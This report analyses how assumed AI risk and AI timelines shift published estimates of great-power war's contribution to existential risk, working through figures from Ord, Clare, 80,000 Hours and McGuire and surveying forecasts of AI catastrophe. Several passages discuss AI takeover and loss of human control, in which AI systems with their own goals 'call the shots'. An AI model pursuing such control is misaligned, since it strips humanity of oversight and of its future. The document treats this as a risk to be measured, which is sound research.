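# How assumed AI risk and AI timelines change estimates of war's contribution to existential risk

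## What it means for war to add to existential risk

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. War between the strongest states might raise that chance, and since the late 2010s a small group of researchers, many of them connected to the effective altruism movement, has tried to estimate by how much. Their estimates depend heavily on how dangerous they assume artificial intelligence (AI) will be and when they assume it will arrive. Two people who agree on every military question can still differ tenfold on how much risk war adds because they disagree about AI.

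### The terms

The usual definition of existential risk, from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. A stable world regime that permanently blocked technological progress would qualify even if nobody died. Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could still continue human history. By Bostrom's definition, the 99% war is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recover, so a war could be the worst event in history and still add little existential risk. Bostrom thinks one might expect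 civilisation to rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail.

Great-power war means direct armed conflict between states with global interests and leading military strength. World War II is the obvious past example, and a war between the United States and China over Taiwan is the future one analysts discuss most. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* lists the United States and China as great powers, with India and Russia as likely additions. *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* (Tse, 2018) uses the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which adds Britain and France but excludes India. Russia's invasion of Ukraine does not qualify under either list, because the United States has not fought Russia directly.

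That boundary excludes civil wars, proxy wars and similar conflicts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that researchers have been too quick to assume these wars matter much less than great-power wars. They can draw in great powers on opposite sides and, more speculatively, push combatants to deploy AI systems they do not fully control. The paper does not estimate the risk from great-power war, so it leaves open how much the two risks differ. This report counts a proxy war only to the extent that it leads to a great-power war. A proxy war's other effects need a separate estimate.

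A risk factor raises existential risk by making other dangers worse, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe itself. Tse compares great-power conflict to tobacco, which kills through lung cancer and many other diseases. Conflict could likewise cause harm in several ways, such as a nuclear winter followed by mass starvation, or a hurried AI programme that sacrifices safety research. Tse cites India, which developed a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China, as a precedent for the second.

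"Advanced AI" here means AI able to do most human intellectual work and to transform the economy and military power. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, uses the related term "transformative AI" for AI that would bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more concretely. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than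 five times as much as the human labour.

AI risk is the assumed probability that advanced AI, once built, leads to an existential catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues worry most that humanity will lose control of its future to agents far more intelligent than itself. An AI risk of 10% means a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe if advanced AI is built. A forecast of AI catastrophe "this century" is different because it also depends on whether anyone builds advanced AI this century.

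An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when advanced AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute collected one in April and May 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert put a quarter of the probability before 2039, half before 2050 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds fall in the late 2050s. This calculation treats the medians as one person's beliefs, which is rough but adequate here. Many other forecasters expect AGI much sooner, within a decade according to Rendall and colleagues.

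### Ord's thought experiment

The best-known estimate of war's contribution comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. His 2020 book *The Precipice* covers existential risks one hazard at a time, then considers how war affects them together. Ord asks readers how much their own estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years would fall if they knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other in that time.

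Ord's answer was something like a tenth. He put the total at about one in six, with unaligned AI as the largest single part, so the contribution of war comes to

$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{60} \approx 1.7 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Without great-power war, the century's existential risk would fall from 16.7% to 15%. By these figures, war contributes more than most of the individual hazards in the book. Ord thought it safe to say that war contributes more than all natural risks combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes.

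Epidemiologists do the same calculation for smoking or alcohol. *Population attributable fraction*, a statistical note in the BMJ, defines the fraction of a disease attributable to an exposure as $(O - E)/O$, where $O$ is the number of cases observed and $E$ is the number expected if nobody had the exposure. With 16.7% for $O$ and 15% for $E$, the formula gives Ord's tenth. The note adds that "attributable" has a causal meaning, which makes the parallel less exact, because *learning* that the great powers will stay at peace for a century is different from *preventing* war between them. If we learned that peace would last, we could infer that diplomacy, arms control and a milder rivalry over AI had probably also reduced the risk. Preventing war without changing those other conditions would remove less risk. Ord has put the question both ways, and his answer is a tenth each time. The causal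 version is the useful one for anybody deciding whether to spend money or effort on preventing war, and it is likely to give the smaller number.

Ord warned readers not to take his estimates as precise, because they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces this caveat. A true figure of half a percentage point or four percentage points would be consistent with his estimate. In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord judged that nuclear risk had gone up since he wrote *The Precipice* and that the picture for AI was mixed. He did not issue new probabilities because he had rounded the old ones so coarsely that none had moved far.

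Below, "war's contribution" means the amount by which existential risk would fall if war were impossible. This is different from the existential risk if war happens, which is named explicitly wherever it is used.

A short formula connects them. Let $p$ be the chance of a great-power war over the period, $r_1$ the existential risk if one happens and $r_0$ the risk if none does. Then, provided that ruling out war changes nothing else,

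$$\text{war's contribution} = p\,(r_1 - r_0).$$

Founders Pledge puts the chance of a major war in the next hundred years at about one in three. Combined with Ord's 1.7 points, that implies an existential risk of 20% in a century with a major war and 15% in a century without one, a gap of 5 points. If the chance of war were only one in ten, the same 1.7 points would require a gap of nearly 17 points, so a war would roughly double the risk. A person who says "1.7 points" and a person who says "20%" may hold the same beliefs, because the first figure takes into account how likely war is and the second is the total risk if war happens. Someone who gives a small figure for war's contribution may therefore still believe that a war would greatly increase existential risk.

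### Three lines of accounting

War's contribution divides into two channels, and tension between great powers gets a line to itself.

| Line | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI channel | Risk that war adds by making advanced AI more dangerous | A government at war deploys a powerful system before its engineers have finished testing it |
| Non-AI channel | Risk that war adds through nuclear, biological or conventional destruction | A nuclear exchange causes a famine from which civilisation never recovers |
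| Tension short of war | Risk from hostility and the expectation of war, without fighting | Two governments drop safety rules to stay ahead of each other, and never fire a shot |

War's contribution is the sum of the first two lines:

$$\text{war's contribution} = \text{AI channel} + \text{non-AI channel}.$$

Some cases could fit either channel. Suppose a country at war uses AI to design a pathogen that then spreads out of control. The destruction is biological, so it belongs in the non-AI channel, even though better AI made it possible. The AI channel covers cases where war makes the AI itself more dangerous, typically because people build it less carefully or give it more power than they otherwise would. This channel's contribution can also be negative. A war that wrecked chip factories might delay advanced AI, and if people used the extra years to make it safer, the war would reduce existential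 risk through this channel.

Tension should be counted separately from war because it can do harm even in a century with no great-power war. *Great power conflict*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an imaginary "tension metre" for international hostility, which would have read high for much of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union never came into direct conflict, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union continued developing biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them. Founders Pledge notes that great-power rivalry could also lead to catastrophe "without a single missile being launched" if it stops countries from coordinating on other dangers.

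A world without war would still have tension if the great powers merely happened never to fight, but if they knew they never would, they would lose much of their reason to arm and race. Ord writes of the *threat* of great-power war as well as of war, so his estimate of a tenth probably includes some of what the table puts under tension. 80,000 Hours estimates a chance of between 0.05% and 2% that war seriously damages the long-term future this century, but counts only catastrophes to which war leads directly. That excludes, for example, a breakdown in coordination that ends with somebody deploying a dangerous AI system by accident. Ord's 1.7 percentage points fall inside that range, but this is little evidence that the two estimates agree, because they count different things.

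### Where the AI assumptions enter

The existential risk that war adds through the AI channel is almost proportional to the assumed level of AI risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a great-power war early enough to affect how people build advanced AI, and that such a war would raise AI risk by half. If AI risk is 10% in peacetime, war would raise it to 15%, so the channel adds 20% of 5 percentage points, or 1 point. If AI risk is 1% in peacetime, the channel adds 0.1 points. The proportionality fails when assumed AI risk is very high, since someone already certain that advanced AI will cause catastrophe can't think war makes it more likely.

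War's effect on AI risk depends on whether it comes before or after advanced AI is built. A war in 2045 can change how carefully people build advanced AI only if they have not already built it. A later war could still make AI more dangerous, for example by pushing commanders to hand AI decisions they would rather keep, but that is a different mechanism and needs a separate estimate. If advanced AI does not arrive by the end of the period being considered, war cannot cause an AI catastrophe within that period. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a one-in-five chance that advanced AI will not arrive this century.

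Both assumptions also affect the non-AI channel, which covers nuclear and biological weapons, though the reasons are less obvious. One reason is that an existential catastrophe can happen only once. If AI risk is high and AI comes soon, then in many possible futures humanity has already lost its potential before a nuclear war in 2080 could destroy it, so the war adds no existential risk in those futures. AI would also change the weapons. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could help states or others invent new biological weapons, or locate the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear deterrence depends on. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite on the other side, expects countermeasures to defeat such tracking, even by a superintelligence. And a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead through AI may decide to fight first, so $p$ also depends on the timeline.

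The tension line depends most plainly on AI timelines, because governments rarely race for a technology they expect in fifty years. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who think a race would be disastrous, judge that China does not yet appear set on one. The tension line includes only the racing that comes from hostility between states, since some racing would go on even between friendly powers. The contest that troubled Ord in 2024 was among companies, mainly Microsoft and Google, and better relations between the United States and China would not have ended it.

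### The claim to test

Great-power war adds to existential risk mainly by increasing the risk from AI if advanced AI is dangerous and near, and mainly by increasing the risk from nuclear and biological weapons if AI is safe or distant.

If AI is safe or distant, war can add little existential risk through AI, so almost by definition most of the risk it adds comes through other channels. The total may still be very small, because it is hard for a war to end humanity's prospects for good.

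The first half is more open to doubt. Founders Pledge's finding that most of the risk from great-power conflict comes through failed cooperation or emerging technologies such as advanced AI gives it some support, but that finding doesn't separate AI from other technologies and includes harm from tension without war. The word "near" is also a problem, because the sooner advanced AI arrives, the fewer years there are for a war to break out first. If it arrived in 2029, AI might be by far the greatest danger of the century, yet great-power war might have contributed very little to that danger. Assuming a higher AI risk therefore raises the estimate of the risk war adds through AI over most of the range of possible values, but assuming an earlier arrival can raise or lower it.

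## Reading published estimates: what they count as AI risk

How much an estimate of war's contribution to existential risk depends on AI can be judged only by finding where AI enters the calculation. AI enters four published estimates in four different places. Their headline figures all overlap between one and two percentage points, but this doesn't show that they confirm each other, because AI's part in them could be anything from almost nothing to almost everything.

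### What nuclear war cannot supply

Ord did not say which hazards account for his 1.7 points, but he did publish a figure for each hazard, and those figures limit how the points can be divided. The researcher Michael Aird collected the figures in 2020 in a database of existential risk estimates.

| Hazard | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
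| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other risks of human origin, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| All other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

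The individual risks add up to about 19%, more than Ord's total of one in six (about 17%). He rounded heavily, and adding the risks counts some futures twice.

Nuclear war, the hazard people most readily connect with great-power war, can account for almost none of the 1.7 points. Ord reached his estimate of one in a thousand by multiplying a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war by a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. If peace between the great powers removed all of that risk, the total would fall by 0.1 points, leaving 1.6 to explain. That assumption is generous, because other nuclear-armed states could still fight. Ord said in 2024 that he had kept the figure low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction, and that he now expected the arsenals to grow. Even if nuclear risk tripled, it would come to 0.3 points,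 less than a fifth of 1.7.

The remaining 1.6 points have to come from AI, engineered pandemics and the two vaguer categories. If they come only from AI and pandemics, in proportion to the size of each risk, great-power war accounts for 12% of each, which is 1.2 points from AI and 0.4 from pandemics. If they are split proportionally across all four categories, including "unforeseen" and "other", AI's part falls to about 0.9 points. AI alone could supply all 1.6 points if war accounted for 16% of AI risk, and pandemics alone could if war accounted for 48% of pandemic risk.

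Biology might well account for more than its proportional share, because Ord's pandemic figure includes biological warfare. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said that not much of the risk came from scientists who modify pathogens for defensive research. He was more worried about pathogens designed to kill, and he noted that militaries have far more resources for this than cults do. Still, 48% is hard to believe, because states also develop biological weapons in peacetime, as the Soviet Union did, and a cult does not need a war to use them. AI therefore probably accounts for a large part of the 1.7 points, perhaps half to three quarters, though Ord's figures don't rule out a much smaller share.

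In the same interview, Ord put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance of losing control of the future if they do at about 20%. Suppose war contributes 1.2 percentage points of risk through AI, and does so only by raising the chance of losing control. That chance would then be 17.6% in a century without great-power war and, taking Founders Pledge's one in three for the chance of such a war, about 25% in a century with one. Someone who accepts Ord's 20% could easily accept that difference. But if someone keeps Ord's 50% and puts the chance of losing control at 2%, total AI risk for the century is only one point, so war cannot contribute 1.2. Only people who roughly share Ord's view of AI, or who would substitute some other large hazard, can use the figure of 1.7.

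It is also unclear which AI risks Ord's 10% covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* distinguishes several possibilities, including systems that pursue goals of their own, systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator, and systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect of working as intended. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions the threats of deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power. The ambiguity matters more for war than for most topics because a government that fears defeat has obvious reasons to misuse a powerful system. If the 10% excludes misuse, it also excludes part of war's effect through AI.

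Ord's treatment of climate change suggests what he counts when he estimates a risk factor. Aird quotes him guessing that existential risk would fall by about 0.1 to 1 percentage points if climate change were not an issue for the next century. Ord's guess included the effects of freeing altruists to work on other problems and of removing the international tension that climate change causes. If he estimated war's effect the same way, the 1.7 points include both diverted effort and tension.

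Ord said that each of his hazard figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so his AI figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. If war accounts for 12% of AI risk across that range, its contribution through AI runs from 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, a ninefold range from one input. At the lower end, the tenth of existential risk that Ord attributes to war would fall below one percentage point in total, unless another hazard made up the difference.

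### Weapons nobody has invented yet

poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, built an estimate from the bottom up. The name is the forum pseudonym of Stephen Clare, who did most of the work at Founders Pledge and later wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to great-power conflict. Clare assigned probabilities to the steps of several pathways from war to existential catastrophe and arrived at a total of 1% to 2% by 2100.

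Clare attributes more than 99% of that total to future military technology because past wars came nowhere near ending humanity. World War II killed about 3% of the world's population, so a war would have to be some thirty times more severe to kill everyone, which seems to require weapons or strategies quite unlike past ones. He cites a guess by the historian Ian Morris that the West's capacity to make war grew fiftyfold in the twentieth century. If that growth continues, this century will produce weapons at least ten times more destructive than thermonuclear bombs, though Clare accepts that the twentieth century may have been an anomaly.

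He estimated the technology pathway twice, once for a century with a great-power war and once for a century without.

| Step | No great-power war | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a transformative military technology | above 50% | above 50% |
| Deployment, given invention | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Existential catastrophe, given deployment | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

War does nothing to the chance of invention here. It acts on deployment, because militaries in a high-stress fight, or on the way to losing one, may use weapons they have not properly tested. It also acts on the chance of catastrophe, because they would deploy the weapons more widely. Taking the middle of each range, with 75% for invention, gives

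$$r_1 = 0.75 \times 0.50 \times 0.1275 \approx 4.8\%, \qquad r_0 = 0.75 \times 0.175 \times 0.0755 \approx 1.0\%.$$

So a great-power war multiplies the risk from new weapons by nearly five, but does not create it.

Clare puts the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%. With that figure and the middle values, futures with a war account for 1.7 percentage points of risk and futures without one account for 0.6. War's contribution in the sense used here, $p\,(r_1 - r_0)$, is 1.3 points. It is unclear which of these the headline "1% to 2%" describes, because Clare's wording supports two readings. At the start of the post he calls it the chance of an existential disaster "due to Great Power war". At the end he describes it as the sum of a list of risks, including the purposeful or unintentional deployment of advanced military technologies, which can happen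 in peacetime.

Clare's numbers also leave unclear whether his total of 1% to 2% includes the peacetime risk. With middle values, the risk from the war futures alone falls inside that range, and the sum of the war and peacetime risks falls slightly above it. But the ranges behind these values are so wide that the result depends on how the middle is calculated. Using the geometric mean, which puts the middle of 0.5% and 25% at 3.5%, lowers the sum to half a percentage point. War's share of the total is less sensitive to this choice. It is roughly 60% to 80% if the total includes the peacetime risk, and 80% to 90% if it doesn't. Applied to Clare's total, these shares give a contribution from war of 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

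Clare does not say how much of this is AI, though he calls it a key question. The lists of possible future weapons he cites include AI, autonomous weapons, directed energy, nanotechnology, biotechnology, hypersonic missiles and antimatter. He finds it hard to imagine what weapons worse than nuclear ones would be, and compares himself to a researcher in the 1930s who cannot foresee the mushroom cloud. The 99% is therefore mostly a judgment about unknown weapons. Readers can attribute nearly all of it to AI if they expect AI to be the century's dominant military technology, or to biology if they worry about engineered viruses.

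Even when read as being about AI, the model covers only AI that militaries deploy. A company that rushes a general-purpose system to market because its government is at war does not fit the steps well. The steps also contain no dates. Clare remarks that deployment depends on when the technology arrives and when the war breaks out, but the model uses a single range for both a war in 2030, before the invention, and a war in 2080, long after it.

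Clare also left tension out of the model because he was too unsure of its overall effect to give a number. He thought it would reduce cooperation and speed up arming, but a divided world might also avoid everyone making the same policy mistake at once, and frightened states might invest more in defences. The sum of the model's pathways therefore includes nothing for tension, though Clare did not think tension was harmless.

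The other pathways, which run through nuclear winter, a victor's permanent rule and a second disaster after the war, account for the remaining 1%. Together they add at most 0.02 percentage points, while Ord gives 0.1 points to nuclear war alone. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is therefore at least five times Clare's, although Clare notes that his total fits well with Ord's tenth. That match is weak evidence that either is right, because Clare had read Ord. Aird also warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who made them had seen each other's numbers.

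Clare expects some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten as research improves, and reports that several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model. He argues that even after such changes, the model would still show that most of the risk comes from new technology. That seems right, but the total would change substantially. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges for a century with a war gives a risk of 0.075%, while multiplying the high ends and treating invention as certain gives 17.5%. Clare says the total tracks almost perfectly how dangerous he assumes future weapons to be.

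### Five equal shares

When Clare returned to the subject for 80,000 Hours, he used a much smaller figure for AI. The organisation had already estimated the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at around 0.01% over the next hundred years, and Clare supposed that about half of that, 0.005%, comes from escalation in a major conflict. He guessed that bioweapons pose a similar or possibly higher risk. He then assumed that conventional war, nuclear war, bioweapons, AI and other future weapons contribute 0.005% each and do not overlap, for a total of 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

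The AI figure is copied from the nuclear figure. If AI risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, this figure would mean that great-power war accounts for one part in 2,000 of that risk, whereas the proportional split of Ord's estimate attributes 12% of it to war. Even if AI risk is 1%, war would account for only one part in 200. The figure makes sense if it covers only AI that kills everyone when used as a weapon during a war. It is far too small for anyone who thinks war would change how carefully people build advanced AI, unless they also think AI is almost perfectly safe.

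The top of Clare's range comes from a different method. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law, a distribution in which enormous events are rare but never negligible, to battle deaths in wars between states since 1816. His parameters imply that any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of escalating to human extinction, so fifty wars in a century would carry a risk of about 1.5%. Clare thought this was too high because it extrapolates to a war more than a hundred times larger than World War II, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. He settled on 0.025% to 1% for an extinction-level war. He guessed that the long-term harm from wars that don't cause extinction is about equally large, which gives his overall range of 0.05% to 2%.

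At the low end of that range, AI is assumed to account for a fifth of the extinction figure and a tenth of the whole estimate. At the high end, AI has no definite share, because that figure comes from a curve fitted to two centuries of battle deaths, with no term for AI. A reader can double the assumed AI risk and recompute the low end, which changes little, but can't do this for the high end. AI also enters the half of the estimate that covers harm short of extinction, because Clare thinks AI could make the values of a war's victors permanent, but he gives no separate number for this.

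Clare's two estimates give AI very different shares of the risk because they start from different weapons. In the earlier estimate, the poppinfresh model, he started from unknown weapons and allowed up to a 25% chance of catastrophe once militaries deploy them in a war. In the later one, for 80,000 Hours, he started from nuclear weapons, which he considers unlikely to end humanity, and gave every other weapon the same figure. AI, bioweapons and other future weapons together account for nearly all of the 1% to 2% in the earlier estimate but only 0.015% at the bottom of the later range, a gap of about a hundredfold. Both estimates leave out the harm from broken coordination, so that omission can't explain the gap, and Clare reports no discovery about AI that would. The later range also tops out at 2%, but that figure comes from the power law rather than from AI.

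### Lost cooperation

A 2025 estimate by the forecaster Joel McGuire covers one possible war and is the only one of the four estimates to use an explicit probability of an AI catastrophe as an input. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger conclude that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100. McGuire did the analysis as a hobby, in about forty hours, and claims no expertise.

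Nuclear war supplies the larger part:

$$37\% \times 50\% \times 5\% \approx 0.9 \text{ points.}$$

About 800 forecasters put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 37%. Multiplying that by a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that the fighting turns nuclear gives about 0.9%. McGuire's own estimate of the chance of invasion is 25%, which would lower the result to 0.6%. Forecasters put the chance of intervention at 62%, which, with the 37% chance of invasion, would raise the result to 1.1%.

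The rest comes from AI and biology. McGuire starts from a combined 10% chance that one or the other kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. An invasion raises that chance by ending cooperation between the United States and China that would otherwise have reduced it. McGuire assumes that people could remove 40% of the risk at all, that 75% of this reduction would need international coordination, that 65% of the coordination depends on the two countries working together, and that an invasion would destroy 33% of their cooperation:

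$$10\% \times 40\% \times 75\% \times 65\% \times 33\% \approx 0.64 \text{ points.}$$

McGuire introduces these numbers as made up for demonstration, but they also contain a mistake. According to a footnote, the 33% assumes that coordination would stop for 25 of the 75 years between an invasion and 2100, so it is the loss *if* China invades. McGuire includes the chance of an invasion in the nuclear calculation but not in this one, so the headline total adds a risk that accounts for that chance to one that assumes the invasion happens. Multiplying the 0.64 points by the 37% chance of invasion reduces them to 0.24, and the total from about 1.6 to 1.2.

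McGuire got the 10% by averaging the answers of subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) in a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. The two groups disagreed widely. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and of a pandemic catastrophe at 1.8%, while the superforecasters put them at 2% and 3.8%. The sum is easy to recalculate with each group's figures, keeping the nuclear term fixed.

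| Inputs | AI (points) | Biology (points) | Nuclear (points) | Total (points) | AI's share | AI's share after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 1.81 | 43% | 23% |
| McGuire's average | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 1.57 | 29% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 10% | 4% |

The last column multiplies the AI and biology terms by the 37% chance of invasion. AI goes from the second-largest source of risk, close behind nuclear war, to the smallest, although the assumptions about Taiwan, China and the United States are the same in each row. The total falls much less, from 1.8 to 1.3, so a reader who looked only at the total would hardly notice the change. The experts and superforecasters also disagree about nuclear war, at 8% and 4% respectively, but McGuire uses those figures only as a sanity check. Scaling the nuclear term to match them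 would narrow the range for AI's share, before the correction, to between 13% and 36%.

The sum also contains an implicit AI timeline. Losing 25 of 75 years of cooperation removes a third of the benefit only if the danger is spread evenly over the 75 years, and the danger from AI may not be. If advanced AI arrives during the freeze, cooperation is missing when it is most useful, and the factor for AI should be close to one instead of a third. AI's corrected term would then triple, from 0.17 to 0.5 points, and AI would make up about a third of the total. If advanced AI arrives before the invasion, or long after cooperation has resumed, the factor could be close to zero.

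A weaker assumption in the sum is that the United States and China, if they stayed at peace, would achieve every reduction in risk that their cooperation makes possible. If they would achieve only half of that reduction, an invasion would prevent only half as much, and the AI and biology terms would halve. Someone who expects no serious cooperation on AI even without an invasion should set the AI term near zero, however dangerous they think AI is.

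Most of what McGuire counts under AI is also tension in the sense used here, or at least not great-power war. The invasion causes the loss of cooperation whether or not the United States fights, and McGuire puts the chance that it fights at 50%, so only about half of the AI term belongs to a great-power war. The estimate leaves out any direct effect of such a war on AI, although McGuire thinks the war would create strong incentives to fast-track AI or biological weapons. It also leaves out the effect of an invasion on the supply of advanced chips, which several commenters thought could outweigh everything else in the estimate.

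The estimates also count different outcomes. McGuire's 1.5 points measure the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, while Ord's 1.7 points measure existential risk. Most catastrophes of the first kind would not be existential, so converting one measure into the other changes the ranking of the hazards. If 2% of nuclear wars end human potential, as Ord supposes, the nuclear term shrinks from 0.9 points to about 0.02 points of existential risk. With McGuire's averaged inputs and the correction, the AI term matches that if 11% of AI catastrophes on this scale are existential. The required proportion is 6% or 7% with the experts' inputs and 39% with the superforecasters' inputs. People who worry about AI mostly fear a permanent loss of control, so many of them would put the proportion well above all of these. For them, AI would be the main way in which an invasion of Taiwan adds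 to existential risk, even though nuclear war accounts for most of McGuire's total.

### A checklist

Before using an estimate of this kind, it is worth being able to answer the following questions.

1. What outcome does the number describe? Extinction, permanent loss of potential and the death of a tenth of humanity can differ by a factor of fifty for the same war.
2. Does it already include the chance that the war happens? If the estimate is a sum, every term needs the same answer.
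3. Has the author subtracted the risk that would exist without the war? If not, the number is too high as a measure of war's contribution.
4. What counts as AI? It may be loss of control, misuse, autonomous weapons or an unnamed part of "future technology".
5. What level of AI risk and what date of arrival does the arithmetic imply, even if the author never mentions them? A risk spread evenly over the century is also a timeline.
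6. Where is tension? An author may include it, leave it out for lack of evidence, or count it as war.
7. Did anyone estimate the AI number, or does it fill a gap? Multiply it by ten and see whether the author's argument would notice.
8. How finely has the author divided the risk? McGuire gives the example of someone who guesses 10% for all catastrophes together, reaches 15% after giving AI, biology and nuclear war 5% each, and reaches 19% after splitting nuclear war by pairs of countries. Part of the difference between a broad guess like Ord's and a detailed model like Clare's may come from this alone.

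## Choosing the level of AI risk

AI risk here means a probability that assumes somebody builds advanced AI, and hardly anyone publishes that figure. Forecasters instead publish the chance of extinction by 2100, of a takeover next year, or of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and their estimates range from about 0.1% to 50%. The level of AI risk chosen can change the estimate of war's contribution through AI a hundredfold, so the choice deserves care before any work on the military side.

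### Current estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023. They asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, as it was in 2016 and 2022. The mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

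Random subsets of the same people answered more direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When asked about any such outcome from AI, 47% of respondents put the chance above 10%. When asked only about outcomes that follow from humans failing to control AI, 51% did. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the narrower question should have received lower answers, so I would not read much into differences of a few points between surveys.

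The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the newest panel figures. In May and June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe is that kills more than 10% of humanity over a five-year period. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimates are 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

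The institute had asked about catastrophes of the same size in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of McGuire's AI figures. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. As Rose Hadshar explains in a summary written with the institute, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accurate predictions and persuasive arguments. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%, well below the 2% and 12% that McGuire used for catastrophe. The groups were small, and Grace and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' 3%.

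Some of the highest recent figures come from people who work on AI safety. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10%, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger considers current risks low, and it describes the figure as the risk without proper safeguards.

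Two months later Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals "call the shots", and that a person who wanted to stop them would have no more chance than a private citizen against the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

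| Who, and when | Outcome | Horizon | Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | "Extremely bad", such as extinction | None | High-level machine intelligence exists | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
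| Expert panel, mid-2026 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | No proper safeguards, in one report | Above 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover | 1 year | None | About 10% |
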